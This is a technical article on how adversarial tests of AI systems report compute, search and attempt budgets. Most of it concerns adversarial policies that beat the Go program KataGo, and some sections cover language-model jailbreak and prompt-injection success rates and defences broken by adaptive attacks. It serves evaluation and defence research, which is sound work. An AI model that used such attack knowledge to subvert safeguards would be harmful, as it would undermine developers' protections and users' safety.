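# Reporting compute and search budgets in adversarial tests of AI systems

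## What an adversarial test measures and whose budget affects it

An adversarial test measures how often an opponent who wants an AI system to fail can make it fail. The system may be a program that plays a board game, where failing means losing, or a language model, where failing usually means giving help that the developer wanted the model to refuse. Developers and outside researchers run these tests because a system can do very well on ordinary inputs and still fail on inputs chosen to make it fail. The result is usually a single percentage, and it depends on both sides' budgets, which are how long each side may think, how much work went into preparing the attack, and how many times the opponent may try.

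*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes a program trained to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. KataGo relies on a neural network and can also search, which means looking ahead through possible continuations before it moves. Against the network with no search, the attacker won all 1,000 games. With 4,096 visits per move (a visit is roughly one position examined), KataGo is much stronger than any human, and the attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games. At 10 million visits per move, which takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware, the attacker won 72% of 50 games. The attacker was the same throughout, so any of the three figures could be reported as the attack's win rate.

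### Targets, attackers and what counts as success

The target is the system under attack, and the attacker is the program, model or person trying to make it fail. The attacker that beat the Go program KataGo is an adversarial policy, which is a game-playing program trained to beat one particular target rather than to play well in general. It lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. It also loses to human amateurs who would have no chance against KataGo. Wang and colleagues look for this pattern, in which the attacker beats KataGo but loses to players KataGo would beat, because a program that won by being better at Go would be a stronger player rather than an attack.

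In games, the usual measure is the win rate, the share of games the attacker wins. The scoring rules also need to be stated, because the winner can depend on them. In *Approximate Exploitability* (2020), Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues trained an attacker that beat a copy of the Go program AlphaZero by exploiting the way computer rules score the final board. Human players would have removed the dead stones and given the game to AlphaZero.

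A tester draws up a list of goals, usually requests that the model should refuse, and a judge (a rule, another model or a person) decides whether a response counts as a failure. The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of goals for which the attacker gets such a response. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that the name is misleading, since it suggests a share of attacks. Language models have no standard rule for when a goal counts as met, so one tester may allow a single try, while another may count the goal as met if any of several hundred tries succeeds.

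The judge's errors also affect the measured ASR. Chouldechova and colleagues work through an example with two models that each truly fail on half the goals, and a judge that is right about 80% of the responses from either. If the judge catches 90% of real failures and wrongly flags 30% of harmless responses from one model, but catches 76% and wrongly flags 16% from the other, the measured ASRs are 60% and 46%. Two equally safe models then appear to differ by 14 points.

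### What the attacker can see

Testers also have to state how much the attacker knows. Under definitions from the US standards institute NIST (2025), a white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system's internals but may be able to send queries and read the answers. Gray-box attacks fall in between.

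Different fields use these labels differently. Wang and colleagues call their access gray-box because the attacker may run KataGo's network on any position and see the output, but cannot read the network's weights. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, split black-box access to language models into two levels, depending on whether the attacker sees the model's numerical scores for possible outputs or only the finished text. Under that scheme, the access in the Go attack looks more like black-box access with scores. Describing what the attacker could query is therefore safer than relying on a label.

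Access to the target system affects how much an attacker can achieve with a given budget. The Go attacker queries KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. Against Leela Zero, another superhuman Go program, it still used KataGo's network for those predictions and won only 6.1% of games. The lower win rate may partly reflect the change of target rather than the lack of access.

### How a Go program searches

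KataGo and its attacker both choose moves by Monte Carlo tree search. The neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of who is winning. The program builds a tree of possible future positions, starting from the current board.

1. It walks down the tree from the current position, at each step taking the move with the best combination of two terms: the average estimate of the positions already examined beyond that move, and a bonus for moves that the network thinks likely but the search has seldom tried.
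2. When the walk arrives at a position that is not yet in the tree, the program adds it and has the network evaluate it.
3. The new estimate feeds into the averages along the path, and the next walk begins.
4. When the budget runs out, the program picks a move, favouring the one with the most positions beneath it.

In symbols, at a position $x$ where the searching player is to move, the walk takes the move $c$ with the largest value of

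$$\bar V(c) + \alpha \, \pi(c) \, \frac{\sqrt{S(x)-1}}{1+S(c)}$$

Here $\bar V$ is the average estimate, $\pi$ the network's probability for the move, $S$ the number of positions in that part of the tree and $\alpha$ a constant that sets the weight of exploration. On the opponent's turns, an ordinary search picks the move that is worst for the searching player. The formula also suggests why search corrects some blunders and not others. The network's probabilities steer the search, so if the network wrongly gives a move a low probability, the search explores that move late.

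Each walk is a playout. Visits also count the positions a program keeps from its previous search because they are still relevant after the opponent's reply. In an example from KataGo's sample configuration file, *gtp_example.cfg*, the program searched 200 positions on its last turn and 50 of them still apply. A limit of 200 visits then allows 150 new positions, for a tree of 200, while a limit of 200 playouts allows 200 new ones, for a tree of 250. In *Difference between -visits and -playouts* (2018), a forum thread that the user tomecki started, the programmer Gian-Carlo Pascutto writes that playouts mean "equal effort each move" and visits mean "equal data each move". Playouts are therefore the better count for a tester who wants to know how much work the computer did. Go papers mostly give visits, and "no search" in them means a single visit, with the network's probabilities alone deciding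 the move.

The actual search may also differ from the stated limit. The sample file contains settings that cut KataGo's search to 40% when it is winning by a wide margin. According to the file's comments, these settings should be removed for matches with fixed compute per move. This matters in adversarial tests because, in the games KataGo lost, its estimated chance of winning was typically above 99% until shortly before its position collapsed. With those settings in place, it would have played much of the game on less than half its nominal budget.

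### Elo ratings

Go researchers often express the effect of search in Elo, a rating scale on which the difference between two players' ratings predicts their results. A player rated $D$ points above an opponent should score $1/(1+10^{-D/400})$ on average, which is 76% for a 200-point lead. The same formula can convert a score into a rating gap. Wang and colleagues had the KataGo network without search play an older KataGo network at 1,600 visits. The network without search won 27 of 3,200 games, which corresponds to a gap of a little over 820 points.

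Elo assigns one number to each player, so it assumes that a player who beats strong opponents will also beat weak ones. The adversarial policy beats KataGo but loses to amateurs, so no single rating fits it. Elo can describe how strong a target is at a given search budget, but the attack's success should be reported separately as a win rate.

### Four budgets

The target and the attacker each have a budget for inference compute, which is the computation a system uses while it plays or answers. The third budget is discovery compute, which the attacker's side uses to find or train the attack before the test. The fourth is the number of attempts.

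These figures are easy to separate for the Go attacker. Each game was one attempt, and the attacker used 600 search visits per move. Its training took about 2,223 GPU-days on V100 processors (a GPU-day is one processor running for one day), or 14% of the compute used to train the target.

The number of attempts affects results more in tests of language models. VentureBeat reported an example from the system card that Anthropic published for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The attack was a prompt injection, which hides instructions in material that the model reads while working for someone else. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking on and no extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt. In a restricted coding environment, the success rate stayed at zero through 200 attempts, so more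 attempts do not always raise it.

| Budget | Example from Go | Example from a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Target's inference compute | KataGo searches 4,096 visits before each move | The model reasons at length before it answers |
| Attacker's inference compute | The adversarial policy searches 600 visits before each move | A second model rewrites the prompt after each refusal |
| Discovery compute | The adversarial policy trains for 2,223 GPU-days | An algorithm optimises a prompt suffix before the test |
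| Number of attempts | A person plays the same program again and again | The attacker tries an injection 200 times |

Mixing these up can reverse a comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a study that reported an ASR of 89% for a method called Generation Exploitation and 31% for an older one, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), against the same Llama 2 model. Generation Exploitation drew 392 responses per goal, under 49 different sampling settings, and kept the most promising. GCG got one response. With 392 tries, even a 1% chance of success per response becomes a 98% chance of at least one success. But GCG first ran 500 steps of optimisation for each goal. At 512 queries per step, the figure that Nasr and colleagues give for the method, that makes 256,000 queries before the one response that counted. The two percentages alone cannot show which attack is more effective, because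 Generation Exploitation had far more attempts and GCG probably used far more discovery compute.

### Why the result is only a lower bound

Game theory has an exact notion of how beatable a player is. Let $v(\pi,a)$ be the average result of a player $\pi$ against an attacker $a$, and $v^*$ the result that perfect play would guarantee. The exploitability of $\pi$ is

$$v^* - \min_a v(\pi,a)$$

which is how far the worst possible opponent can push the player below that guarantee. Any actual attacker does at most this much damage, so its success sets a floor under the exploitability and never a ceiling. Finding the true minimum means working through the whole game. That is feasible for small games but not for Go, which has around $10^{172}$ possible states.

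Timbers and colleagues measured how much an attack can underestimate exploitability, using simple poker players whose true exploitability they could calculate. Against a player that acts at random, their learned attacker found 98.9% of the known exploitability, while an established method built on poker-specific rules found 64.6%. Against a player that always calls, the learned attacker found 69% and the poker method found 99.1%. A tester with only one of these tools would have underestimated one of the two players' exploitability by about a third, and could not have detected the error from the result alone.

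The same thing happens when people try to defend the target. In December 2022 KataGo's developers began training it on positions from the attack, and the original attacker's win rate fell, reaching 0 of 50 games against one new network at 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker for another 1,155 GPU-days, and it won 47% of 400 games against that network at 4,096 visits. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) did the same with a later network that never lost to the original attacker. Retraining raised the attacker's win rate from 0% to 92% and used 8% as much compute as the defence had. Among language models, Nasr and colleagues broke 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported ASRs near zero, and achieved ASRs above 90% against most of them.

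The bound applies to the attacker's true success rate, which the measured rate can exceed because of a lucky run of games or a judge that flags harmless answers. It also applies only to a target at one fixed budget, since KataGo at 10 million visits is in effect a different player from KataGo at 4,096. The fall from 97% to 72% in the opening case therefore need not mean that the underlying weakness shrank by as much. The attacker had trained against targets with at most 131,072 visits, and its search modeled KataGo as a player that does not look ahead. An attacker built for 10 million visits might do better, though training one would be very expensive.

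Even if more effort can always raise the figure, Nasr and colleagues think the attacker should have no limit. They want to know whether a defence works, so they consider only the strongest possible attacker, and they don't regard a defence as secure if a cluster of processors can break it in 24 hours. This leaves out how hard a weakness is to find. In an example from *Approximate Exploitability*, a strong chess program with one obscure losing line and a program that always resigns are equally exploitable in theory, although the first program's weakness is much harder to find. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) makes the same point with two language models that both show an ASR of 100%, although one takes ten times as much effort to break. Nasr and colleagues are right that a low figure from a low-effort attack proves very little. But once both systems have been broken, the effort required is the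 main thing left to compare, and real attackers do have to spend it. Tseng and colleagues accordingly define robustness by how much compute it takes to train a winning attacker and by how well the target can overcome its weaknesses when it gets more compute during play.

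## How win rates in Go change with each side's search

A win rate in Go applies only to the pair of search budgets used in the match. To measure how it changes with search, a tester has to repeat the match with more or less search on one side and plot the results as a budget curve. Two studies of KataGo did this in detail. Wang and colleagues attacked KataGo both as released and with one hard-coded fix. Tseng and colleagues attacked later versions that KataGo's developer or the researchers had trained or rebuilt to resist such attacks. The attackers in both studies used 600 visits per move unless stated otherwise, and most of the experiments varied the target's search.

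### A passing attack and a cyclic attack

Wang and colleagues first trained an attacker against KataGo with no search, and it learned to win by getting KataGo to pass too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and computer rules then score the board as it stands. The attacker takes one corner and leaves stones scattered through the area that KataGo evaluates as its own. KataGo passes because it predicts a win by a wide margin. The attacker then passes too, and KataGo loses most of its points because the scattered stones are still on the board. The attacker won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo with no search.

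KataGo needs very little search to defeat this attack. In a further test, an attacker searching 200 visits won all 160 games against KataGo with no search, but only 15.3% when KataGo searched 8 visits. Part of the drop came from the way the attacker searches. When its search tree reaches a position where KataGo is to move, the standard method (A-MCTS-S) samples a move from KataGo's network, as if KataGo did not search. A second method, A-MCTS-R, runs a simulated KataGo search at each of those positions. This takes far more compute, because it multiplies the attacker's computation by the number of visits simulated. With the second method, the attacker won 87.8% of games when KataGo searched 8 visits and 8% at 16, and it could not exploit KataGo at 32 or more.

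At 8 visits, the same attacker beats the same target in 15% or 88% of games, depending on how it predicts the target's moves. A report that gave only the two visit counts would omit this setting. The target's strength also matters when interpreting a win rate. From a chain of matches between programs, Wang and colleagues estimate that this network plays like a weak professional without search and is superhuman beyond 128 playouts per move. The passing attack failed well below that level of search, so its near-perfect headline win rate was against a player that strong humans could also beat.

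The team then blocked the trick with a rule that forbids KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the outcome. The passing attacker lost all 1,000 games against this defended version. To check whether the rule weakened KataGo's play, the team had the defended version play the undefended one. The defended version was almost as strong, winning 456 of 1,000 games with no search on either side and 461 of 1,000 with 2,048 visits each.

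Training a new attacker against the defended version of KataGo produced the cyclic attack, in which KataGo builds a ring of stones and the attacker captures it. This attack still works when KataGo uses far more search.

| Version of KataGo | Target visits per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defended | No search | 1,048 | 100% |
| Defended | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Undefended | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
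| Undefended | 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| Undefended | 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The two rows at 4,096 visits test whether the cyclic attack depends on the passing rule. The cyclic attacker beats both the version defended by the rule and the undefended one. The test matters because the rule had created a weakness. In a standoff known as seki, whichever player moves first loses stones, and a player who is not allowed to pass has to move. Another attacker the team trained learned to set up these standoffs, and it beat the defended version but lost to the undefended one.

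The attacker's win rate drops by 25 percentage points as the target's search grows about 2,400-fold, from 4,096 to 10 million visits. The win rate fell more steeply with search after the developer of KataGo began training KataGo on cyclic positions. The retrained attacker won 47% of games against the May 2023 network when that network used 4,096 visits, and 7 of 40 (17.5%) when it used 100,000.

### What the target's extra search corrects

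The falling curve suggests that search makes KataGo harder to exploit, but the win rates alone cannot establish this. The attacker had not trained against such large budgets and did not allow for KataGo's search, and either could explain some of the fall. Wang and colleagues add that extra search might make KataGo less likely to form rings without making it better at judging them.

A Go expert on the team took ten games that KataGo had lost at 1,600 visits to an earlier version of the attacker, and found the last position in each from which KataGo could still have won. The team then gave KataGo more search in those fixed positions, so the attacker's play could not affect the result. KataGo ranked a winning move first in two of the ten positions at 5,000 visits, five at 50,000, seven at 250,000 and eight at 500,000. Ten hand-picked positions are a small sample, but they show more search correcting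 KataGo's misjudgement itself.

An attacker trained against more search can set traps that take more moves to complete. The team compared 25 games that the earlier attacker won with 25 that the final attacker won against KataGo at 10 million visits. KataGo's last chance to save the game came an average of 6.4 moves before the capture of the ring in the earlier attacker's games and 8.4 moves before it in the final attacker's. The team also picked five games that KataGo had lost at 1 million visits, went back to the last winnable position in each, and let KataGo search it for 1 billion visits. It still chose a losing move in all five. For some positions, then, even a thousand times more search does not prevent the mistake, but because the five games were chosen from KataGo's losses, the result does not mean that it would lose every game at 1 billion visits.

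Some of the fall in the attacker's win rate comes from its own mistakes. It lost 9 of its 50 games against KataGo at 1 million visits, and in 5 of those 9 it had reached a winning position and then let the ring escape. The team replayed the five positions with the attacker simulating some of KataGo's search. The attacker found the right move in two positions when it simulated 10 visits, in three with 100, in four with 10,000 and in all five with 100,000. Winning those five games would have raised its win rate from 82% to 92%. Simulating 100 visits adds about 60,000 visits to each of the attacker's moves, which is small compared with KataGo's 1 million. The measured curve therefore probably overstates how much search protects KataGo.

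A chess experiment shows how much a searching player's performance depends on how it models its opponent. In *Search-contempt*, Joshi (2025) had the program Leela Chess Zero play without its queen against a fixed, weaker opponent. Ordinary search assumes that the opponent will reply as well as the program itself would. Joshi's method searches the opponent's replies normally for a set number of visits, then freezes the frequency of each reply, so the imagined opponent keeps making a weaker player's mistakes while the program looks further ahead.

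| Positions searched per move | Win rate with ordinary search | Win rate with the opponent's replies frozen |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23.43% | 36.76% |
| 800 | 35.25% | 57.81% |
| 20,000 | 25.40% | 81.73% |

With ordinary search, Leela Chess Zero did worse at 20,000 positions than at 800, because its search allowed for replies that its opponent would not find. In Go, the attacker's standard search makes the opposite error and models KataGo as weaker than it is. Leela Chess Zero is a strong general player and was not trained to beat this opponent, so Joshi's result is about search rather than adversarial policies. But it gives testers good reason not to conclude that more search cannot help when an attacker's win rate stays flat or falls as it searches more, since the attacker may only need a better model of the target.

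### Several attackers against one target

Tseng and colleagues tested three defences. The first was KataGo's own training on cyclic positions, which they tested by attacking the strongest network from the end of 2023 and a newer one from May 2024. They estimate that both networks are superhuman at 64 visits per move. For the second defence, they took the undefended network from the first study and trained it for nine rounds, in which target and attacker took turns adapting to each other. The resulting target, v9, has an estimated Elo rating of 5,017 at 4,096 visits, more than 1,100 points above the highest rating any human had reached.

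The researchers then trained new attackers against each target.

| Target | Attacker's name in the study | Win rate at a lower target budget | Win rate at a higher target budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 network | gift-adversary | 91% at 512 visits | Falls sharply beyond 1,024 visits |
| December 2023 network | continuous-adversary | 65% at 4,096 visits | 27% at 65,536 visits |
| May 2024 network | big-adversary | 75% at 4,096 visits | 56% at 65,536 visits |
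| v9 | stall-adversary | 91% at 512 visits | 5% at 4,096 visits |
| v9 | atari-adversary | 81% at 512 visits | 4% at 4,096 visits |
| v9 | a9 | 59% at 4,096 visits | 42% at 65,536 visits |

The rows for v9 show how misleading one point on a curve can be. When v9 uses 4,096 visits, a9 wins more than half its games, and it still wins 42% when v9 has sixteen times as much search. A developer who saw only the stall-adversary's results might reasonably decide to run v9 at 4,096 visits, because v9 looks almost defenceless at 512 visits but nearly safe at 4,096. The stall-adversary's curve measures how well one attack works as v9's search increases. To describe how vulnerable the target is, a tester needs the best result that any available attacker achieves at each budget.

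Training conditions do not reliably predict which attackers will keep working as the target searches more. The three that attacked v9 all trained against it at no more than 512 visits, yet only a9 remained effective far beyond that. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a9 may have benefited from more training, or from starting with an attacker that already beat a target with a lot of search. The second explanation does not fit every case, because the big-adversary and the stall-adversary both started from late attackers and trained on similarly coarse schedules, but only the big-adversary remains effective at high visits.

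The gift-adversary's decline is easier to explain. It induces KataGo to give away two stones that KataGo's search predicts it will win back, but a rule against repeating earlier board positions prevents the recapture. The attack works only if KataGo searches that part of the board enough to favor the gift but not enough to find what follows. Because the loss is always only a few moves away, more search finds it. In a cyclic attack, the decisive mistake can come many moves before the capture, which makes it easier for an attacker to hide the mistake from the search. This difference can't fully explain the results, since the stall-adversary and the atari-adversary also use cyclic attacks and their win rates fall just as quickly.

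The third defence changed the design of the network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which processes the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods, and KataGo's developer had suggested that this might be why it misjudges large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The new program is weaker than KataGo at the same search budget, and they rate it superhuman at 65,536 visits but just short of that at 32,768. The original cyclic attacker won only 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. After further training against the new program, the attacker won 78% at 65,536 visits.

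*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports a more encouraging result from a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. On 24 games of the cyclic attack supplied by Wang and colleagues, the probability of a successful attack was 23.91%, compared with 70.44% for a purely convolutional network. The mixed design seems to judge rings better. However, the attack in those games had been developed against KataGo, and no attacker had trained against the new network. The jump from 2.5% to 78% in the other transformer experiment, even with the target searching far more, shows that a low success rate for an unadapted attacker guarantees little.

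### Does the attacker win by searching more?

Some of the highest win rates in the second study came from games in which the attacker searched 600 visits and the target only 512. These wins don't necessarily show a flaw in the target, since an ordinary program with a larger search budget might also win by looking further ahead.

Tseng and colleagues tested whether the gift-adversary, the atari-adversary and the stall-adversary were winning only because they searched more than their targets. They kept the targets at 512 visits and reduced the adversaries' search. At 64 visits, an eighth of the targets' budget, the adversaries won between 55% and 91% of games, and the stall-adversary did as well as it had at 600 visits. With no search, they won between 13% and 29%. Search helps the adversaries carry out their attacks, but they don't need to search more than their targets to win.

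Wang and colleagues ran a similar experiment with the defended KataGo fixed at 4,096 visits and about 150 games at each setting. The cyclic attacker did best with 128 to 600 visits. Using more than 600 did not improve its win rate and may have lowered it. More search also did not make the passing attacker effective against KataGo with 8 visits. These results apply to attackers that model KataGo as a player without search, so they do not rule out gains from using the same compute on a better model of KataGo.

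At the far end of the first study's curve, the target examined more than 16,000 times as many positions per move as the attacker, so out-searching cannot explain the attacker's wins there. Further evidence comes from the Go expert on the team, who learned the cyclic attack by studying the attacker's games and then used it without computer help to beat KataGo at 100,000 visits. He also won 14 of 15 games against the strongest KataGo bot then available on a public Go server.

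Visit counts give only a rough comparison of the two sides' compute, because the attacker's own network is much smaller than KataGo's, but its search also calls KataGo's network to predict replies. This imprecision matters less when testing whether the attacker's win rate holds up after a large cut in its search. A tester can check that with a few dozen extra games per setting.

### Does the attacker win by being stronger?

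Even at equal visits, a high win rate can come from ordinary playing strength. Tseng and colleagues had the undefended KataGo network play v9, the version that had been through nine rounds of defensive training, with 4,096 visits on each side. The undefended network won 66% of the games, although it had never trained to exploit v9. It was stronger by an estimated 107 Elo points, and a gap of that size predicts a score of about 65%.

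The attacker a9 won 59% of its games against the same target at the same target budget. A ranking by win rate alone would place an unmodified Go program above a9 as an attack on v9, even though a9 was trained specifically to beat v9. The comparison also shows how defensive training can reduce a program's general strength somewhat, and how that reduction can be mistaken for a remaining weakness when only the win rate is reported.

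The sign of an exploit is that the attacker beats the target but loses to players whom the target beats, a pattern that game theorists call non-transitivity. The first study's attackers lost to human amateurs. A team member who was a novice at Go beat the cyclic attacker by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another, and beat the passing attacker easily. The cyclic attacker also played over 2,300 games in a month on a public server and earned a rank of about 17 kyu, a beginner's level.

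The attacker may have been at a disadvantage in those games, because its search predicted the humans' replies with KataGo's network, and people do not play like KataGo. The chess results show how much a wrong model of the opponent can hurt play. But Wang and colleagues doubt that an accurate model would have helped the attacker much, since their attackers do poorly even against other versions of KataGo. A program that was really stronger than KataGo would also be very unlikely to lose to beginners just because it overestimated them.

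A program that had become generally stronger should do well against a range of opponents. The retrained attacker from the first study learned to beat KataGo's newer network, but its win rate against the older network at 4,096 visits dropped from 97.3% to 55.8%, over 380 games. In the second study, the gift-adversary won 91% of games against the December 2023 network but none against the original undefended network, even when that network searched only 4 visits.

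Tseng and colleagues also define a standard called human robustness. A target is not human-robust if an observer who knows everything about the game could hand some of the target's moves to a person of ordinary skill, and that person would consistently and deliberately save the game. In most of the cyclic attacks, an amateur could save the game by capturing the small group inside the ring before the ring was captured. An amateur would be unlikely to save a close game that v9 was losing to the undefended KataGo, since both play far above human level. The test distinguishes a blunder from a narrow difference in strength, but it requires an expert to review the games and works only where people can recognise the right move.

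### Inference-compute robustness

A target that recovers quickly with more search is in a better position than one that does not, even if both lose equally often at first. Tseng and colleagues call this property inference-compute robustness. Let $w_a(b)$ be the target's win rate against attacker $a$ when the target searches $b$ visits per move. The target's inference-compute robustness against $a$ is the rate at which $w_a(b)$ rises as $b$ increases. With several attackers, the overall measure is the lowest of these rates, since an opponent can choose the attack that search does least to stop.

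Based on the published win rates, v9 gains roughly 29 percentage points on average against the stall-adversary each time its search doubles between 512 and 4,096 visits. Against a9, it gains about 4 points per doubling between 4,096 and 65,536 visits. The undefended KataGo gains about 2 points per doubling against the original cyclic attacker between 4,096 and 10 million visits. The 4-point and 2-point averages do not show that v9 is twice as robust as the undefended KataGo, because they come from different parts of the curves and win rates tend to change less near 0% or 100%. The definition has no standard unit or range of budgets, and anyone who reports such a slope should include the win rates and visit counts used to calculate it.

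Tseng and colleagues judge whether a rise in win rate is slow by comparing it with self-play. They hold one copy of the target at a fixed search budget, increase the search budget of another copy, and record how quickly the second copy's win rate rises. This shows how much extra search normally helps against an opponent with no special knowledge of the target's weaknesses. If the target's win rate rises much more slowly against an attacker, the extra search is failing to correct whatever the attacker exploits.

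In the first study, Wang and colleagues estimate that an older KataGo network gains about 834 Elo points in self-play when its search increases from 1,600 to 80,000 visits, or roughly 148 per doubling. At that rate, a copy with sixteen times the search of another should win about 97% of their games. But when v9's search increased sixteenfold, from 4,096 to 65,536 visits, its win rate against a9 rose only from 41% to 58%.

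On the study's plots, the strongest attackers stay above the self-play line, so the defended targets need more search to beat them than to beat a copy of themselves. Tseng and colleagues conclude that none of their defended targets has strong inference-compute robustness. Against the gift-adversary and the atari-adversary, the targets recover about as quickly as the self-play line would suggest, so a tester who had found only those two attacks could have reached the opposite conclusion. Some of a target's apparent recovery at high visits may come from the attacker's model making worse predictions.

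## Converting visits and training runs into compute

A visit count gives the size of a player's search tree, but two trees of the same size can take very different amounts of computation to build. Go programs use neural networks of different sizes, and the attacker's search runs the target's network as well as its own. To compare the two sides' effort, a tester has to convert visits into floating-point operations (FLOPs), which do not depend on the hardware. Discovery compute needs a similar conversion, usually into GPU-days on one type of processor. The choices made in these conversions can change the result considerably. Between the two Go studies, the reported compute for the original cyclic attack fell from 14% to 10% of the target's training compute, although neither the attack nor the target had changed.

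### The cost of a visit

Most visits require the network to evaluate one position. Wang and colleagues measured the compute used per evaluation with two software tools and averaged the results. The attacker's network, which has 6 blocks of layers, uses $7.0 \times 10^{8}$ FLOPs per evaluation. KataGo's 40-block network uses $3.34 \times 10^{10}$, about 48 times as much.

The networks' sizes explain these figures. A convolutional network applies nearly all its parameters at each of the board's 361 points, and each use takes one multiplication and one addition. KataGo's network has 46.6 million parameters, so an evaluation should take about $2 \times 361 \times 46.6$ million FLOPs, or $3.37 \times 10^{10}$. The same calculation for the attacker's 1.0 million parameters gives $7.2 \times 10^{8}$. Both estimates are within 4% of the measured cost, so a tester can make a good estimate for such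 a network from its parameter count alone.

Comparisons at equal visits favour larger networks because they ignore this difference in compute per evaluation. The training history in the KataGo repository lists ratings for networks using 1,200 visits each, with a warning that these reflect fixed tree size, "NOT fixed computation time". At the end of the run it describes, the best 40-block network was rated 1,919 Elo and the best 20-block network 1,645, a gap of 274 points. But the 20-block network uses half as much compute per evaluation, so it could search twice as many positions with the same compute. If doubling its search added about 148 points, as it did for the older KataGo network in the first study, the gap at equal compute would be about 126 points.

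### One move at 600 visits against 4,096

In the standard match of the first study, the attacker uses 600 visits per move and KataGo uses 4,096, or 6.8 times as many. We can convert these visits to FLOPs by assuming that each visit takes one network evaluation, that neither side reuses earlier computation, and that only the networks use compute.

KataGo's move then takes $4{,}096 \times 3.34 \times 10^{10}$, or $1.37 \times 10^{14}$ FLOPs. If the attacker used only its own small network, its move would take $600 \times 7.0 \times 10^{8}$, or $4.2 \times 10^{11}$ FLOPs, and KataGo would do 326 times as much computation per move.

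The attacker also uses KataGo's network to predict replies. Tseng and colleagues estimate that about half of the attacker's 600 visits call KataGo's network instead of the attacker's own. Those roughly 300 calls make up 98% of the attacker's computation.

| Player | Calls to the small network | Calls to KataGo's network | FLOPs per move | KataGo's compute as a multiple of the attacker's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
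| KataGo, 4,096 visits | 0 | 4,096 | $1.37 \times 10^{14}$ | |
| Attacker, own network only | 600 | 0 | $4.2 \times 10^{11}$ | 326 |
| Attacker, predictions included | 300 | 300 | $1.02 \times 10^{13}$ | 13 |

KataGo still uses far more compute than the attacker, but the factor is 13 rather than 326. Multiplying the attacker's visits by the compute needed to run its own network once would understate the attacker's compute by a factor of about 24.

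By the same arithmetic, when attackers in the second study used 600 visits against targets with 512, the targets still did about 1.7 times as much computation, because their networks take about as much computation to run as the 40-block one. The two sides would do equal amounts if the target had about 306 visits. Tseng and colleagues used this ratio when they trained their defended target against frozen attackers, giving it 300 visits per move to keep the two sides' computation similar.

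Modeling the target more accurately can make the attacker use more compute than the target instead of less. With the more compute-intensive search method from the first study, simulating KataGo's full 4,096 visits at 300 positions would take the attacker about 300 times the compute KataGo uses for its own move. A results table would still list both versions of the attacker as "600 visits".

The assumption of one evaluation per visit is least reliable when there is no search. For the current position, KataGo can average the network's output over up to eight rotated and reflected copies of the board. This adds almost no compute to a search of 4,096 visits, but a move "without search" could require eight evaluations instead of one.

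### Savings from the cache

KataGo caches network evaluations and reuses them when different move orders lead to the same position, or when it returns to a position from an earlier turn. David Wu, KataGo's creator and main developer, told Wang and colleagues that this typically reduces compute by 20% to 50% from what the visit count implies. KataGo's 4,096-visit move would then take between $0.68 \times 10^{14}$ and $1.09 \times 10^{14}$ FLOPs. If caching reduces the attacker's compute by the same share, KataGo still uses 13 times as much compute as the attacker. If it doesn't reduce the attacker's compute at all, the factor falls to between 7 and 11.

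The saving also depends on the settings. The default cache holds about a million evaluations and takes roughly 1.5 gigabytes of memory, according to *gtp_example.cfg*, which recommends a larger cache for searches of tens of thousands of visits or more. A search of 10 million visits could fill the default cache several times over. A tester who wants an exact figure should therefore have the program count its network evaluations during the match. A standard discount is less reliable and can count the same saving twice if the tester has already subtracted positions kept from the previous turn.

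### Search threads

A program with several search threads explores several paths through its tree at once. Each thread chooses a path before the others have returned their evaluations, so it has less information than a single thread would have at the same point. The search finishes sooner, but the program usually plays worse for a fixed number of visits. Converting visits into FLOPs does not reveal this difference in strength, because the number of evaluations is about the same.

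In *KataGo V1.3* (2020), a forum thread with Limeztone, jann and Uberdude, Wu, posting as lightvector, pointed out that a fixed number of playouts gives a constant strength only if the tester also states the number of threads. He added that only a single-threaded test is strictly hardware-independent, because multiple threads behave differently on different hardware. KataGo's sample configuration sets six threads and includes advice to tune the number for each machine, so two people who follow that advice and report the same visit limit may be testing slightly different players.

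At 65,536 visits, Tseng and colleagues' vision-transformer program has an estimated 3,974 Elo with one thread and 3,848 with 64 threads, the configuration they put on a public Go server. The highest rating any human had reached was 3,877, so only the single-threaded version of the two counts as superhuman.

The researchers calculated the second rating by subtracting 2 Elo from the first for each of the 63 extra threads, so threads account for the whole difference between the two. They based this on KataGo's internal benchmarks, which suggest that above 5,000 visits each extra thread lowers the rating by about 2 Elo. They did not measure the loss by playing the two versions against each other. The 64-thread version reached ninth place on the server and won two of three games against professionals, which is compatible with either rating.

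In the first study, Wang and colleagues normally gave KataGo one thread, but used 10 threads at 1 million visits and 1,024 at 10 million so that games would finish in a reasonable time. The attacker's 72% win rate at 10 million visits might have been lower against a single-threaded KataGo. The rule of 2 points per thread can't be used to estimate how much lower, because it would subtract 2,046 points, which is more than the network gains from going from no search to 512 playouts. The loss per thread is probably smaller in such a large search, since 1,024 threads are a tiny share of 10 million visits.

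### Adding up days on different processors

Training the cyclic attacker took about 933 days of processor time on four types of graphics processor. Wang and colleagues converted this into days on a V100, the type KataGo's developer had used. Most of the compute was used to play training games, so they based the conversion on how quickly each type of processor could generate games.

| Processor | Days used | V100 days per day | V100 GPU-days |
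|---|---|---|---|
| A4000 | 61.8 | 1.07 | 66 |
| A6000 | 348.6 | 1.70 | 594 |
| A100, 40 GB | 299.7 | 2.84 | 852 |
| A100, 80 GB | 222.9 | 3.19 | 711 |

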